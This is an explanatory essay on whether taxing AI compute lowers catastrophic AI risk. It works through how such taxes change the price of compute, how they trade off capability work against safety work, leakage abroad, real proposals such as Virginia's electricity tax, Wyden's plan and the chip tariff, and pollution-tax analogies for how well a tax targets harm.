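# When Taxing Compute Improves AI Safety and When It Only Slows Progress

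## What compute taxes are and how they could change risk

A compute tax is a charge on owning or using the computing power that companies need to develop and run artificial intelligence. "Compute" is short for computing power and covers the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Governments can also make compute more expensive or scarcer by limiting chip exports or putting a charge on the power that data centres draw. All of these measures have a similar effect on companies that build AI, which get less compute for their money.

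The safety argument for taxing compute is that more powerful AI systems generally take more compute to build, so making compute more expensive should slow their arrival and leave more time to find out how they might cause serious harm and to prevent it. But safety research also needs compute. A company that can afford less of it may cut back on testing before it cuts back on its next model, and a competitor in another country may not have to cut back at all. The tax rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether a tax would lower the risk of serious harm, raise it, or delay everything by a few months and change little else.

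### Where the compute goes

The amounts of compute involved are large and growing fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 1.7 million "H100-equivalents" at the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit because developers run many different chips. OpenAI's fleet had 1.9 gigawatts of power by then, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier.

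A developer divides its compute among training, experiments, serving customers and safety work. Training produces a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Before committing to a big training run, researchers carry out experiments, which include smaller trial runs, tests of new methods and whole models that the company never releases. Serving customers, which the industry calls inference, means running the finished model each time someone asks a chatbot a question. Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, training it to be honest, and running a second model that watches the first for bad behaviour. Training and experiments mostly make systems more powerful, and together they are usually called "capability work".

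Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. Using press reports, it estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, or roughly 60 to 40. The final training runs, which produce the released models, are a small part of research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put them at 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The figures were 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. A tax on only those final runs would miss most of what developers spend on improving models.

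Safety's share is much harder to estimate because these breakdowns count it as part of research. The newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) uses a rough staffing estimate to argue that investment in safety roles is negligible compared with investment in capability, though headcount is a poor guide to chip-hours. It does seem clear that safety researchers want more compute than they have good ways of using. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), argues that the field needs methods for turning additional compute into more honest models and better monitoring, rather than one clever idea. If so, safety researchers need chips as other AI developers do, and would pay the same tax on them.

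Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using around 10% to 15%. A tax on all AI compute would therefore fall mainly on companies that aren't building the most powerful models.

### Taxing the machine or taxing its use

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), two economists writing for the Brookings Institution, distinguish between taxing a stock and taxing a flow. The stock is the hardware, and a government can tax each chip or data centre once at purchase or every year. The flow is the computing that hardware does, which a government can measure in hours of chip time, arithmetic operations, or tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write).

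A tax on owning chips and a tax on using them affect a developer at different times. An annual charge for owning a chip is the same whether the chip runs all day or sits idle, so it affects how many chips a company buys but doesn't make the next experiment more expensive once the company has them. A charge per hour or per operation raises the cost of every run, including runs on old hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI points out, and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A tax on ownership would therefore reach them only through the rent.

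A tax on tokens sold to consumers is narrower still. It covers only one of the four uses, since nobody buys the tokens produced in a training run or a safety test. Korinek and Lockwood see this as an advantage. They want to raise revenue without discouraging investment, so they would exempt businesses from token taxes and, as long as humans remain the economy's main consumers, exempt AI development from compute taxes. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities would want nearly the reverse, because they hope to slow AI development. The exemption for AI development would also cover safety work.

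Public discussion often conflates taxes on computing power with taxes on tokens. According to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, "compute tax" can mean a tax on data-centre operators or a tax on the tokens that businesses and consumers use. In The American Prospect, US Representative Greg Casar proposes counting both tokens and the computing power behind them, so that companies can't lower their tax by manipulating the token count.

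An export limit works like a tax on the stock of chips, except that it raises no government revenue. It caps the number of chips foreign buyers can get, which makes each one worth more to them. An energy charge raises the cost of every hour a chip runs, so it works like a tax on the flow of compute. It adds the most to the cost of running chips that need a lot of electricity for each calculation.

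### Taxing harm and taxing what goes into it

The standard economic argument for taxing harmful activities is that they create externalities, which are costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision behind them. Factory smoke is the textbook case. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists catastrophic risk among AI's externalities, alongside more ordinary ones like higher electricity bills near data centres. A developer that released a disastrous system would suffer some of the damage itself, but most of it would fall on everyone else, so the developer has too little reason to be careful.

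The textbook remedy is a direct tax on harm, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou. For example, a power station pays for each tonne of a pollutant it emits, at a rate equal to the damage a tonne does. It can then cut its bill however it likes, by burning less coal or fitting a filter.

An input tax is a tax on something used in production. If the government taxes coal, a power station will burn less of it, but the owner gains nothing from fitting a filter, because a filter does not reduce the coal bill. Compute taxes share this weakness. A developer owes the same tax on a thousand chip-hours whether it spends them testing a model for dangerous abilities or making the model more dangerous.

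The literature doesn't always distinguish between taxing a harm and taxing a proxy for it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), for example, gives three possible bases for a Pigouvian tax on AI: the electricity that data centres use, the carbon emissions from AI, and the number of FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations) that each company performs. The emissions tax is a direct tax on climate harm, but none of the three directly taxes the risk of an AI catastrophe. The main reason to consider taxing compute is that officials can count chips and read electricity meters, whereas no instrument measures the probability that a training run will end in disaster. That leaves open whether compute tracks danger closely enough, and it doesn't answer the general objection to taxing inputs that leads Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, to compare a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial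 revolution.

### Scale, mix and leakage

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for capability work, 5 for safety work and 45 to serve customers. These numbers are invented, though the split between research and customers is close to OpenAI's. If a tax raises the price of compute and the developer has to give up 20 units, the effect on risk depends on which uses it cuts.

| | Capability | Safety | Customers | Safety units per 100 of capability |
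|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 50 | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| Equal proportions | 40 | 4 | 36 | 10 |
| All from capability work | 30 | 5 | 45 | 16.7 |
| Safety work first | 50 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

In the last row, the developer can't take all 20 units from safety work, which only has 5. The closest it can get is to end safety work and take the other 15 from elsewhere, in this case from customers.

In the row with equal proportions, the developer does less of everything and the balance stays as it was. Whatever this does to risk is the scale effect. In the other two rows the balance changes as well, and the change in risk that comes from the new balance is the mix effect. A little algebra separates them. Write C for total compute and s for the share that goes to safety. Then

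change in safety work = (old s × change in C) + (new C × change in s)

where the first term is scale and the second is mix. When the whole cut comes from capability work, safety loses 1 unit through scale (5% of 20) and gains 1 through mix, because its share rises from 5% to 6.25% of the remaining 80. It ends where it started. When the developer cuts safety first, safety loses the same 1 unit through scale and another 4 through mix.

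Suppose that before the tax, a developer is ten months of capability work away from a dangerous ability and ten months of safety work away from a safeguard against it. Suppose also, as a simplification, that a unit of compute always buys the same amount of progress. If the tax leads the developer to cut both kinds of work equally, both the ability and the safeguard arrive at twelve and a half months, so the gap between them is still zero. If the developer takes the whole cut from capability work, the safeguard is ready at ten months and the dangerous ability takes nearly seventeen. If it cuts safety work first, the ability arrives at ten months and the safeguard is never finished. The total cut is the same size in all three cases, so a forecast of how much compute a tax will remove is of little use for judging safety without a forecast of what the developer will cut.

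The developer could also take all 20 units from the compute that serves customers. Capability and safety work then stay at 50 and 5, so the tax doesn't affect the race between them, at least until lost sales reduce next year's budget. It may still reduce the harm that people do with existing models, since fewer copies are running.

Leakage is the increase in untaxed activity elsewhere for each unit of taxed activity that a policy removes. If a tax removes 20 units of compute in one country and 8 reappear in a country without the tax, leakage is 40% and global compute falls by only 12 units. Faivre and Cen expect some leakage from a tax on electricity or water, because companies may shop around for the lowest rate or move their computing offshore.

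Leakage can also lower the ratio of safety work to capability work. The equal cut left 40 units of capability work and 4 of safety work. If the 8 units that moved abroad go to a developer that does no safety work, the world has 48 units of capability work and 4 of safety work. That is 8.3 units of safety per 100 of capability, down from 10 before the tax. There is slightly less AI development overall, but more of it is careless. The result would be different with a careful developer abroad, so the effect of a leak can't be judged by its size alone.

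### What the 2026 debate is about

The idea of a compute tax spread quickly in 2026. In May, Korinek told the Wall Street Journal that six months earlier people heard about it only in "very select circles", according to PYMNTS. Fear for jobs was the main reason it spread, and most of the proposals reflect that. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data-centre electricity, chips, tokens and much else. The aims in its summary are revenue, a fair contribution from companies, compensation for local costs, fewer layoffs, less speculative investment and a check on concentrated power, but they don't include reducing catastrophic risk. Casar wants to slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme, while *Warren for TIME* (2026), from Elizabeth Warren's Senate office, presents a tax on data centres' energy use as a way to fund investment in people.

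The former presidential candidate Andrew Yang wants the government to tax AI instead of labour, as Angelo (2026) reports in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, thinks governments should consider such a tax as "a sensible policy lever" for slowing automation. Michel (2026) quotes this remark and disagrees with it in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, predicts that the tax would hold back productivity and send investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide, which amounts to a forecast of leakage close to 100%. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo also warns of a move overseas, according to PYMNTS, and adds that more expensive compute would slow useful work such as drug discovery.

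Much of this debate has no bearing on safety. ITIF argues that at most about 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. If that is correct, it weakens the case for a tax to protect workers, but it doesn't affect whether a future system could cause a catastrophe. Likewise, even if Yang's side is right and a compute tax would be excellent for workers, it could still make AI more dangerous if developers covered the cost by testing less. The arguments about leakage and about taxing harmless uses at the same rate as dangerous ones do apply to safety, because they concern how a tax affects compute, whatever the tax is for.

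The revenue from a compute tax can also affect safety if a government spends it on safety work. Faivre and Cen suggest using it to fund AI oversight, which is short of money and expertise. But raising revenue is in tension with slowing AI down. Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI. A government that counts on the revenue needs companies to keep buying nearly as much compute as before.

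## Working out how much a policy raises the price of compute

Proposals for taxing AI usually set a rate on something other than compute itself, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity, a chip or a dollar of a data centre's sales. A 50% tax on one of these can matter about as much as a 3% tax on another. To compare them, convert each rate into the percentage it adds to the cost of an hour of computing:

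rise in the cost of compute = tax rate × taxed item's share of the cost × pass-through

Pass-through is the share of a tax that reaches the buyer as a higher price. If a government puts a 10% tax on something that makes up half the cost of compute, and sellers pass on 80% of it, compute becomes 4% more expensive.

This step rules out many AI taxes because they don't change the cost of compute. Ramzanali sorts the 34 options for the United States into six groups. The last column below follows from the sum above, not from Ramzanali's catalogue.

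| Group | Options | Who pays | Effect on the price of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre taxes | 10 | Operators, owners, investors, cloud providers | Direct |
| Chip taxes | 2 | Data centre operators, chip importers and exporters | Direct |
| Data taxes | 3 | Model makers, platforms, data brokers | None |
| AI company and product taxes | 10 | AI companies and business users | Mostly none, though a token tax makes serving customers dearer |
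| Automation taxes | 4 | Employers | None |
| General tax reforms | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy people, heirs | Small |

The data centre group includes taxes on electricity, water, emissions, property and gross receipts, along with the loss of federal tax breaks. The two chip options are a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. The product group includes a windfall profits tax, which Gordon and Patel point out wouldn't discourage AI use, because taxing a true windfall doesn't reduce the investment that produced it. That may be good tax policy, but it wouldn't help slow AI development.

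### Electricity's share of the bill

Data centres draw enormous amounts of power, but the chips cost so much that electricity is a small part of the total. Epoch AI models a typical American AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, owned and run by one of the giant cloud companies known as hyperscalers. Once the price of servers and buildings is spread over their working lives, the site costs about $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its full power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. So the electricity bill is

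1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 billion kWh

7.1 billion kWh × $0.0834 ≈ $0.59 billion

or about 7% of the annual cost. With full pass-through, a 10% charge on electricity makes compute 0.7% more expensive and a 50% charge makes it 3.5% more expensive.

The 7% depends heavily on how long the servers last. Epoch AI puts the annual cost at about $13 billion if owners replace their computing equipment after three years and $7 billion if they keep it for seven. Electricity is 4.5% of the total in the first case and 8.4% in the second, so a 50% charge on electricity raises the total by between 2.3% and 4.2%.

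An owner deciding whether to keep old chips running has already paid for them, so electricity makes up a much larger share of the avoidable cost than it does for someone buying new chips. An electricity charge therefore does more to encourage owners to retire old chips than to discourage them from buying new ones. It also rewards getting more computing out of each kilowatt-hour, which is the main response Faivre and Cen expect. They think such a tax may not reduce the number of data centres at all.

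### Chip taxes and who absorbs them

Hardware makes up a much larger share of the cost of compute than electricity does. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. The cost model converts purchase prices to annual costs at 24% for servers and networks and 13% for buildings, so hardware costs $7.2 billion a year and the rest of the capital costs $1.8 billion. Electricity brings the total to $9.6 billion, somewhat above the figure in the other model, and hardware accounts for about three quarters of it. A 10% tax on hardware would therefore raise the cost of compute by 7.5%, roughly ten times as much as a 10% tax on electricity.

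That result assumes buyers bear the whole tax, but they may not when chips are scarce. Suppose Nvidia can make only a million of a certain chip this year, and the last one goes to a buyer who would pay at most $40,000. Without a tax, that's the price. If the government adds a 25% tax, this buyer still won't pay more than $40,000 in total. To sell every chip, Nvidia has to lower its price to $32,000, and the other $8,000 goes to the government. Buyers pay what they paid before and get the same number of chips, so pass-through is zero. Nvidia will accept the lower price as long as it is comfortably above the cost of making the chip.

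For a market with many competing sellers, economists have a general formula:

pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

When the price rises by 1%, supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase output, and demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If factories can't produce any more, supply elasticity is zero and the seller bears the whole tax. If they can expand easily at the same cost per chip, supply elasticity is very large and buyers bear nearly all of it. This is only a rough guide for AI chips, because Nvidia dominates the market and uses that position to set its prices.

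Chips looked scarce in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a 40% rise in rental prices for the H100, a chip several years old that might have been expected to get cheaper. The investor Tunguz quotes Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying in mid-2026 that the company remained "supply constrained", and Amazon's Andy Jassy as expecting shortages to last through 2027. So a new chip tax might at first come largely out of sellers' profits.

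Sellers may not absorb the tax. A seller that has kept a waiting list instead of charging all that buyers would pay can add the tax to its price without selling less. If only one country has the tax, the seller can also send chips to untaxed buyers abroad, so buyers at home must pay more to keep their supply. Supply also isn't fixed over several years, because lower profits give chipmakers less reason to build new factories. It is therefore safer to calculate the price increase for a range of pass-through rates, meaning the share of the tax that is added to the price. A 25% tax on all AI hardware would not raise the cost of compute at zero pass-through, but would raise it by about 9% at half and about 19% at full.

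### How much less buyers would buy

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to whatever price rise reaches them. A company with a fixed budget for compute has an elasticity of −1, which is a useful benchmark. If the price rises by 25%, the same budget buys 1/1.25 as much compute, or 20% less.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the elasticity of demand for AI tokens using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many companies. Better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, so comparing price with use across models would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. The researchers therefore focused on open-source models, which several companies sell at different prices, and compared sellers of the same model on the same day. When one seller's price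 was 1% higher, it sold about 1.1% fewer tokens.

This estimate is probably too high for a tax in the short run. If one seller is expensive, customers can switch to another that offers the same model, but switching doesn't avoid a tax on all sellers. OpenRouter's software also steers some requests towards cheaper sellers, so part of the measured response isn't a decision by customers. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller. They don't rule out a larger response over the years, since firms take time to decide how much to use AI.

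Investors see signs of that larger response. Citadel Securities' *Elastic Expectations* reports that token prices fell 40% between the end of June and August 2026, while AI spending per employee at the top 1% of firms rose by about half in July. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* finds that spending grew at every level of the industry as prices fell. But models were also getting better and more firms were trying them, so demand would have grown even at constant prices. Wing acknowledges that its comparison mixes different measures and shows only the direction of the response, not the elasticity.

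For safety, the most important question is how a leading developer changes its research and training when chips cost more, and none of these figures covers that. Customers' demand for tokens is at best a stand-in. Values of 0.5 and 1 (dropping the minus sign) are reasonable working assumptions, but they should not be treated as measurements.

### Setting the cut against growth

A 5% fall in chip sales would be a disaster in most industries. In AI it could amount to a few weeks of growth. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubled about every nine months. If a tax cuts sales by a fraction x, the setback is the time that growth needs to make up the loss:

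setback = 9 months × log2(1 ÷ (1 − x))

For a 20% cut, log2(1/0.8) is about 0.32. The industry needs 0.32 of a doubling to get back to where it was, which takes 2.9 months. If the elasticity stays the same at every price, the price rise converts directly into time:

setback = 9 months × elasticity × log2(1 + price rise)

| Rise in the price of compute | Setback, elasticity 0.5 | Setback, elasticity 1 |
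|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 4 days |
| 3% | 6 days | 12 days |
| 10% | 19 days | 1.2 months |
| 25% | 1.4 months | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 2.6 months | 5.3 months |

These delays don't accumulate while the tax stays in place. After a permanent 25% price rise, sales reach each later level 2.9 months late but still double every nine months. To slow that doubling, a government would have to keep raising the tax rate, or the tax would have to discourage companies from building new chip factories.

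The total stock of chips also falls behind more gradually than sales do, because developers keep the chips they already have. Suppose sales have been doubling every nine months for years and no chips wear out. Nine months after a tax cuts sales by 20%, the total stock is only 10% smaller than it would have been without the tax, a delay of about 1.4 months. The delay approaches the full 2.9 months only as taxed chips come to make up nearly all of the stock.

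The faster computing power grows, the less a given cut delays progress. In 2023 the computing power added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year, so a 20% cut would have caused a delay of only a month and a half. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown in growth since 2024, though it isn't statistically significant. If growth does slow, the same tax will cause a longer delay.

### Virginia's electricity tax

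Virginia was the first US state to tax data centres' electricity directly. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2028. The tax covers both utility power and power that operators generate themselves, so a data centre can't avoid it by installing its own gas turbines. It applies to data centres whether or not they are used for AI, except those that mainly provide internet access or communication services.

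For Epoch AI's model site, the tax comes to $78 million a year, which is 13% of the electricity bill but only 0.9% of the cost of compute. Even if a tax at this rate applied worldwide and operators passed on all of it, the setback would be about four days, assuming an elasticity of 1.

Virginia refunds any revenue from its data centre electricity tax above $600 million a year, less administrative costs, in proportion to what each operator paid. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) describes this as a cap on annual collections. The refunds begin once data centres use more than about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, nearly eight times the consumption of the model site. If they used 80 billion, Virginia would collect $880 million and return about $280 million, lowering the effective rate to 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. Above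 the threshold, operators in effect split a fixed $600 million bill according to their electricity use, so the industry as a whole pays no extra tax for using more.

Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data centre equipment, which Wingfield notes is long-standing. Because hardware is about three quarters of the cost of compute, even a 5% sales tax on it would raise that cost by nearly 4%, roughly four times as much as the new electricity tax does. Even with the electricity tax, compute in Virginia is therefore cheaper than it would be if the state charged ordinary sales tax on servers.

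### The Wyden proposal

On 6 August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed a federal tax on data centres (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*). *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, 2026) describes a tax on operators' gross receipts, meaning everything they take in before subtracting costs, at "a low single-digit rate". It is a white paper and not yet a bill. The staff asked for comments by the end of August and expected to release draft legal language in the autumn.

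At an illustrative tax rate of 3%, an operator has to raise its prices by 3.1% to keep the same income after tax. The price of compute rises by the same 3.1%, because the tax falls on the whole service and not on one input. With an elasticity of 1, the setback is about 12 days.

If Google trains a model in its own data centre, it sells nothing, so a simple tax on receipts would miss the training run. Much of the industry's capability work would go untaxed for this reason. The staff address the problem by estimating a minimum level of receipts from the data centre's costs plus a profit margin. The largest operators, which might be defined as companies with more than $25 billion in data centre assets, would pay tax on this minimum or on their actual receipts, whichever was greater.

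The white paper also proposes a lower tax on equipment that predates 2024, except for the largest companies. Computing power has been growing so fast that this reduction should make little difference to frontier AI.

Michel (2026), of the Cato Institute, objects that even a low rate on revenue could take more than 100% of profit, and that the tax could end new data centre development. The arithmetic is right for a business with thin margins. One that keeps $2 of every $100 in revenue can't pay a 3% tax and stay profitable unless it raises its prices. But in a shortage, operators either earn more than that or have tenants who would pay more, so the tax is more likely to end new development in a glut. The staff say the tax won't end data centre development and would raise money for communities and workers.

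The other half of the plan gets less attention but could cost operators about as much. Wyden would stop new data centres from using "bonus depreciation", which lets a company deduct the full price of equipment from its taxable profit at once. A profitable company with a 21% tax rate saves $21 immediately when it buys a $100 server. If it has to spread the deduction over five equal yearly amounts, starting at purchase, the saving is worth about $18 at an 8% discount rate, which in effect makes the server about $3 more expensive. Senator Mark Warner has a similar plan. The Tax Foundation objects that both plans would draw arbitrary lines between kinds of investment and might push some investment overseas.

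### A chip tariff that American data centres don't pay

President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced AI chips in January 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The tariff's effect on the cost of compute for American data centres is close to zero. A 25% tax on all AI hardware, if fully passed on to buyers, would raise the cost of compute by about 19%, by far the largest increase of any measure considered here.

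The reason is that the tariff has a list of exemptions, which includes US data centres, research and development, start-ups and the public sector (GHY, *U.S. Imposes 25% Tariff on Semiconductors Under Section 232*, 2026). The law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), describes the tariff as covering products "not intended for use in the United States". Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, calculates that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 without meaningfully paying the duty.

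Most of the chips that are taxed are only passing through the United States. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the government collects the tariff when chips enter the country, even if they are going on to customers in China. It announced the tariff a day after easing the export rules for some of these chips. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) argues that the tariff is effectively an export tax. It raises the price of compute for some of America's rivals but not for buyers in the United States.

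The US exempts data centres from its semiconductor tariff, but a review that could end the exemption was nearly two months overdue in late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government was looking to introduce a broad chip tariff with exemptions for companies that commit to US manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). In early December the administration was still threatening Samsung and SK hynix with higher tariffs (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). Korean companies have more than 70% of the world market for DRAM, the working memory that AI servers need.

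At the import volumes of early 2026, a 25% duty without the exemption would bring in about $36 billion every six months. If the duty covered all server hardware, the setback could range from zero, if chipmakers absorbed the whole duty, to a little over two months, if they passed all of it on to buyers and the elasticity were 1.

### Why revenue is a poor guide to the slowdown

A compute tax can raise tens of billions of dollars without slowing AI much. An example is a 25% tax in a market where buyers spend $100 billion a year on compute.

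| Response to the tax | Revenue | Fall in compute sold | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers absorb all of it | $20 billion | 0% | None |
| Full pass-through, elasticity 0.2 | $24 billion | 4% | Under 3 weeks |
| Full pass-through, elasticity 1 | $20 billion | 20% | 2.9 months |

The revenue is nearly the same in all three rows, so a forecast of what a tax will raise is almost no help in predicting how much it will slow AI. The conflict Gordon and Patel see between raising money and reducing AI use also seems fairly mild at this rate, since moving from the second row to the third costs the government only $4 billion a year. The conflict becomes sharp if buyers are much more sensitive to price, or if developers find ways to train models with less of whatever the government taxes. Gordon and Patel expect the base of a compute tax to shrink in this second way as training becomes more efficient.

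A tax of 1% to 3% of the cost of compute might influence where companies build, but it would hardly affect the pace of AI development, despite Senator Mike Rounds's claim in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026) that taxing AI would slow it down. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 3% increase in about three days.

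An electricity tax would have to be very large to cut compute sales by 20%. If data centres pass the full tax on to buyers and the elasticity of demand is 1, the price of compute has to rise by 25%. For Epoch AI's model data centre, that requires a tax of about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is 27 times Virginia's tax rate and more than three times the price of the electricity.

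## Checking how closely compute tracks risk

A tax can make compute much more expensive and still do little for safety if most of the compute it discourages was harmless. Economists use "targeting" to mean how closely the thing a government taxes tracks the harm it wants to reduce. They have studied it mainly through pollution, because governments have often taxed fuels and products when they couldn't measure emissions. They have also estimated how much benefit is lost when a tax is poorly targeted.

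### Three ways to cut pollution

Coal-fired power stations give off sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Bovenberg, Goulder and Jacobsen (2007), in *Industry Compensation and the Costs of Alternative Environmental Policy Instruments*, describe three ways their owners can cut these emissions. They can change their inputs, for example by using more equipment and labour to get the same electricity from less fuel. They can clean the exhaust with a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur dioxide. Or they can produce less electricity. A tax encourages a method only if it lowers the tax bill.

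| Tax on | Rewards changing inputs | Rewards cleaning up | Rewards producing less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fuel | Yes | No | Yes |
| The industry's output | No | No | Yes |

How much a fuel tax loses by ignoring scrubbers depends on the pollutant. Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001), in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry*, treat a tax on the carbon in fuel as a direct tax on carbon dioxide, because the carbon that goes into the furnace comes out of the chimney and removing it creates too much solid waste to be worthwhile. Smulders and Vollebergh (2001), in *Green Taxes and Administrative Costs*, think the link is looser, since some ways of removing carbon exist. The sulphur in fuel can be a poor guide to sulphur emissions, because two power stations burning the same coal can emit very different amounts if only one has a scrubber. A tax on the sulphur in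 fuel gives owners a reason to buy cleaner coal but no reason to fit a scrubber, unless the government refunds the tax to those who do, as Sweden has done.

Bovenberg and colleagues used a model of the American economy to estimate the cost of a tax that ignores scrubbers. Cutting the electricity industry's sulphur dioxide by 25% cost the economy 9.9 times as much with a fuel tax as with an emissions tax. Under the emissions tax, 89% of the reduction came from cleaning the exhaust, and electricity output fell by 1.4%. The fuel tax had to reach 193% of the fuel's price for the same cut, and output fell by 15%. A rule limiting emissions per unit of fuel, which works mostly by making owners clean their exhaust, cost only 8% more than the emissions tax.

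These ratios depend heavily on how easy it is to clean up. When Bovenberg and colleagues doubled their model's parameter for this, the fuel tax cost 29 times as much as the emissions tax. When they halved it, the fuel tax cost 3.8 times as much. When they made cleaning up impossible, the two taxes cost the same.

### Taxing everything the industry sells

Fullerton and colleagues studied a cruder tax, on the output of a polluting industry. In their model, firms make a clean good with labour alone and a dirty good with labour and emissions. Makers of the dirty good can emit less by using more labour, and households can buy less of it. A tax on emissions encourages both responses, while a tax on output only encourages households to buy less.

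If neither tax exists yet, a small output tax raises welfare less than half as much as a small emissions tax. Welfare here includes both consumption and environmental quality. The gap grows when firms can more easily replace emissions with labour. It hardly depends on how readily households switch between goods, since both taxes encourage such switching.

Surprisingly, the best output tax in the model raises the price of the dirty good by as much as the ideal emissions tax would, which is 12% in the central case. A government therefore shouldn't keep a tax low just because it is badly aimed. The output tax already misses the gains from cleaner production, and lowering it would also lose some of the gains from lower sales.

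Applying this result to compute would be risky. An output tax at worst leaves firms' emissions per unit of output unchanged. If a compute tax led developers to make each system less safe, however, the best rate would be lower than this rule suggests, and could be zero.

### A scrubber that runs on the taxed fuel

In AI, the risk of serious harm corresponds to emissions, and safety work corresponds to the scrubber. A compute tax doesn't reward safety work, and it also makes that work more expensive because safety work uses compute. A fuel tax would have the same effect on scrubbers if they burned coal. A compute tax is therefore even more poorly targeted than a fuel tax.

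Changing inputs also works differently for AI than for pollution. A power station that burns less coal emits less sulphur, but a developer who makes up for lost compute with better algorithms and builds an equally capable system hasn't made it any less dangerous. Of the three ways to cut pollution, only producing less has a dependable counterpart under a compute tax.

How much this weakens the case for the tax depends on how effective safety work is. Some people believe that no known method would make a very powerful system safe. If they are right, AI risk is like carbon, which has no scrubber worth fitting, and a compute tax loses little by failing to reward safety work. Others believe that more testing and monitoring could remove most of the danger. If so, AI risk is like sulphur, which scrubbers can remove, and the tax fails to reward the cheapest remedy. Pessimists about safety research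 therefore have more reason to favour a compute tax, and the case for one weakens as safety methods improve.

### Measuring how well a proxy works

*The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple way to score an imperfect tax. The method is to plot each product's harm against the quantity the government can tax, then draw the straight line that fits the points best. The statistic R² is the share of the variation in harm that this line accounts for. It runs from 0, when the taxed quantity doesn't predict harm, to 1, when it predicts it perfectly. Under certain conditions, R² is also the share of the ideal tax's benefit that the imperfect tax achieves.

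The calculation is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared tax errors ÷ sum of squared differences from average harm)

where a tax error is the gap between a product's tax and the harm it does. The errors are squared because a tax that is wrong by twice as much changes twice as many purchases, and each of those changes does twice as much damage on average.

The result compares both taxes with a uniform tax, which charges every product the average harm. It also needs the imperfect tax to follow the best-fitting line, and three further conditions to hold:

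- Each product does a fixed amount of harm, whatever the tax.
- Sales respond to price in a straight line over the range of taxes in question.
- Tax errors are unrelated to how strongly buyers react to a product's price, and products with similar errors are no closer substitutes than other products.

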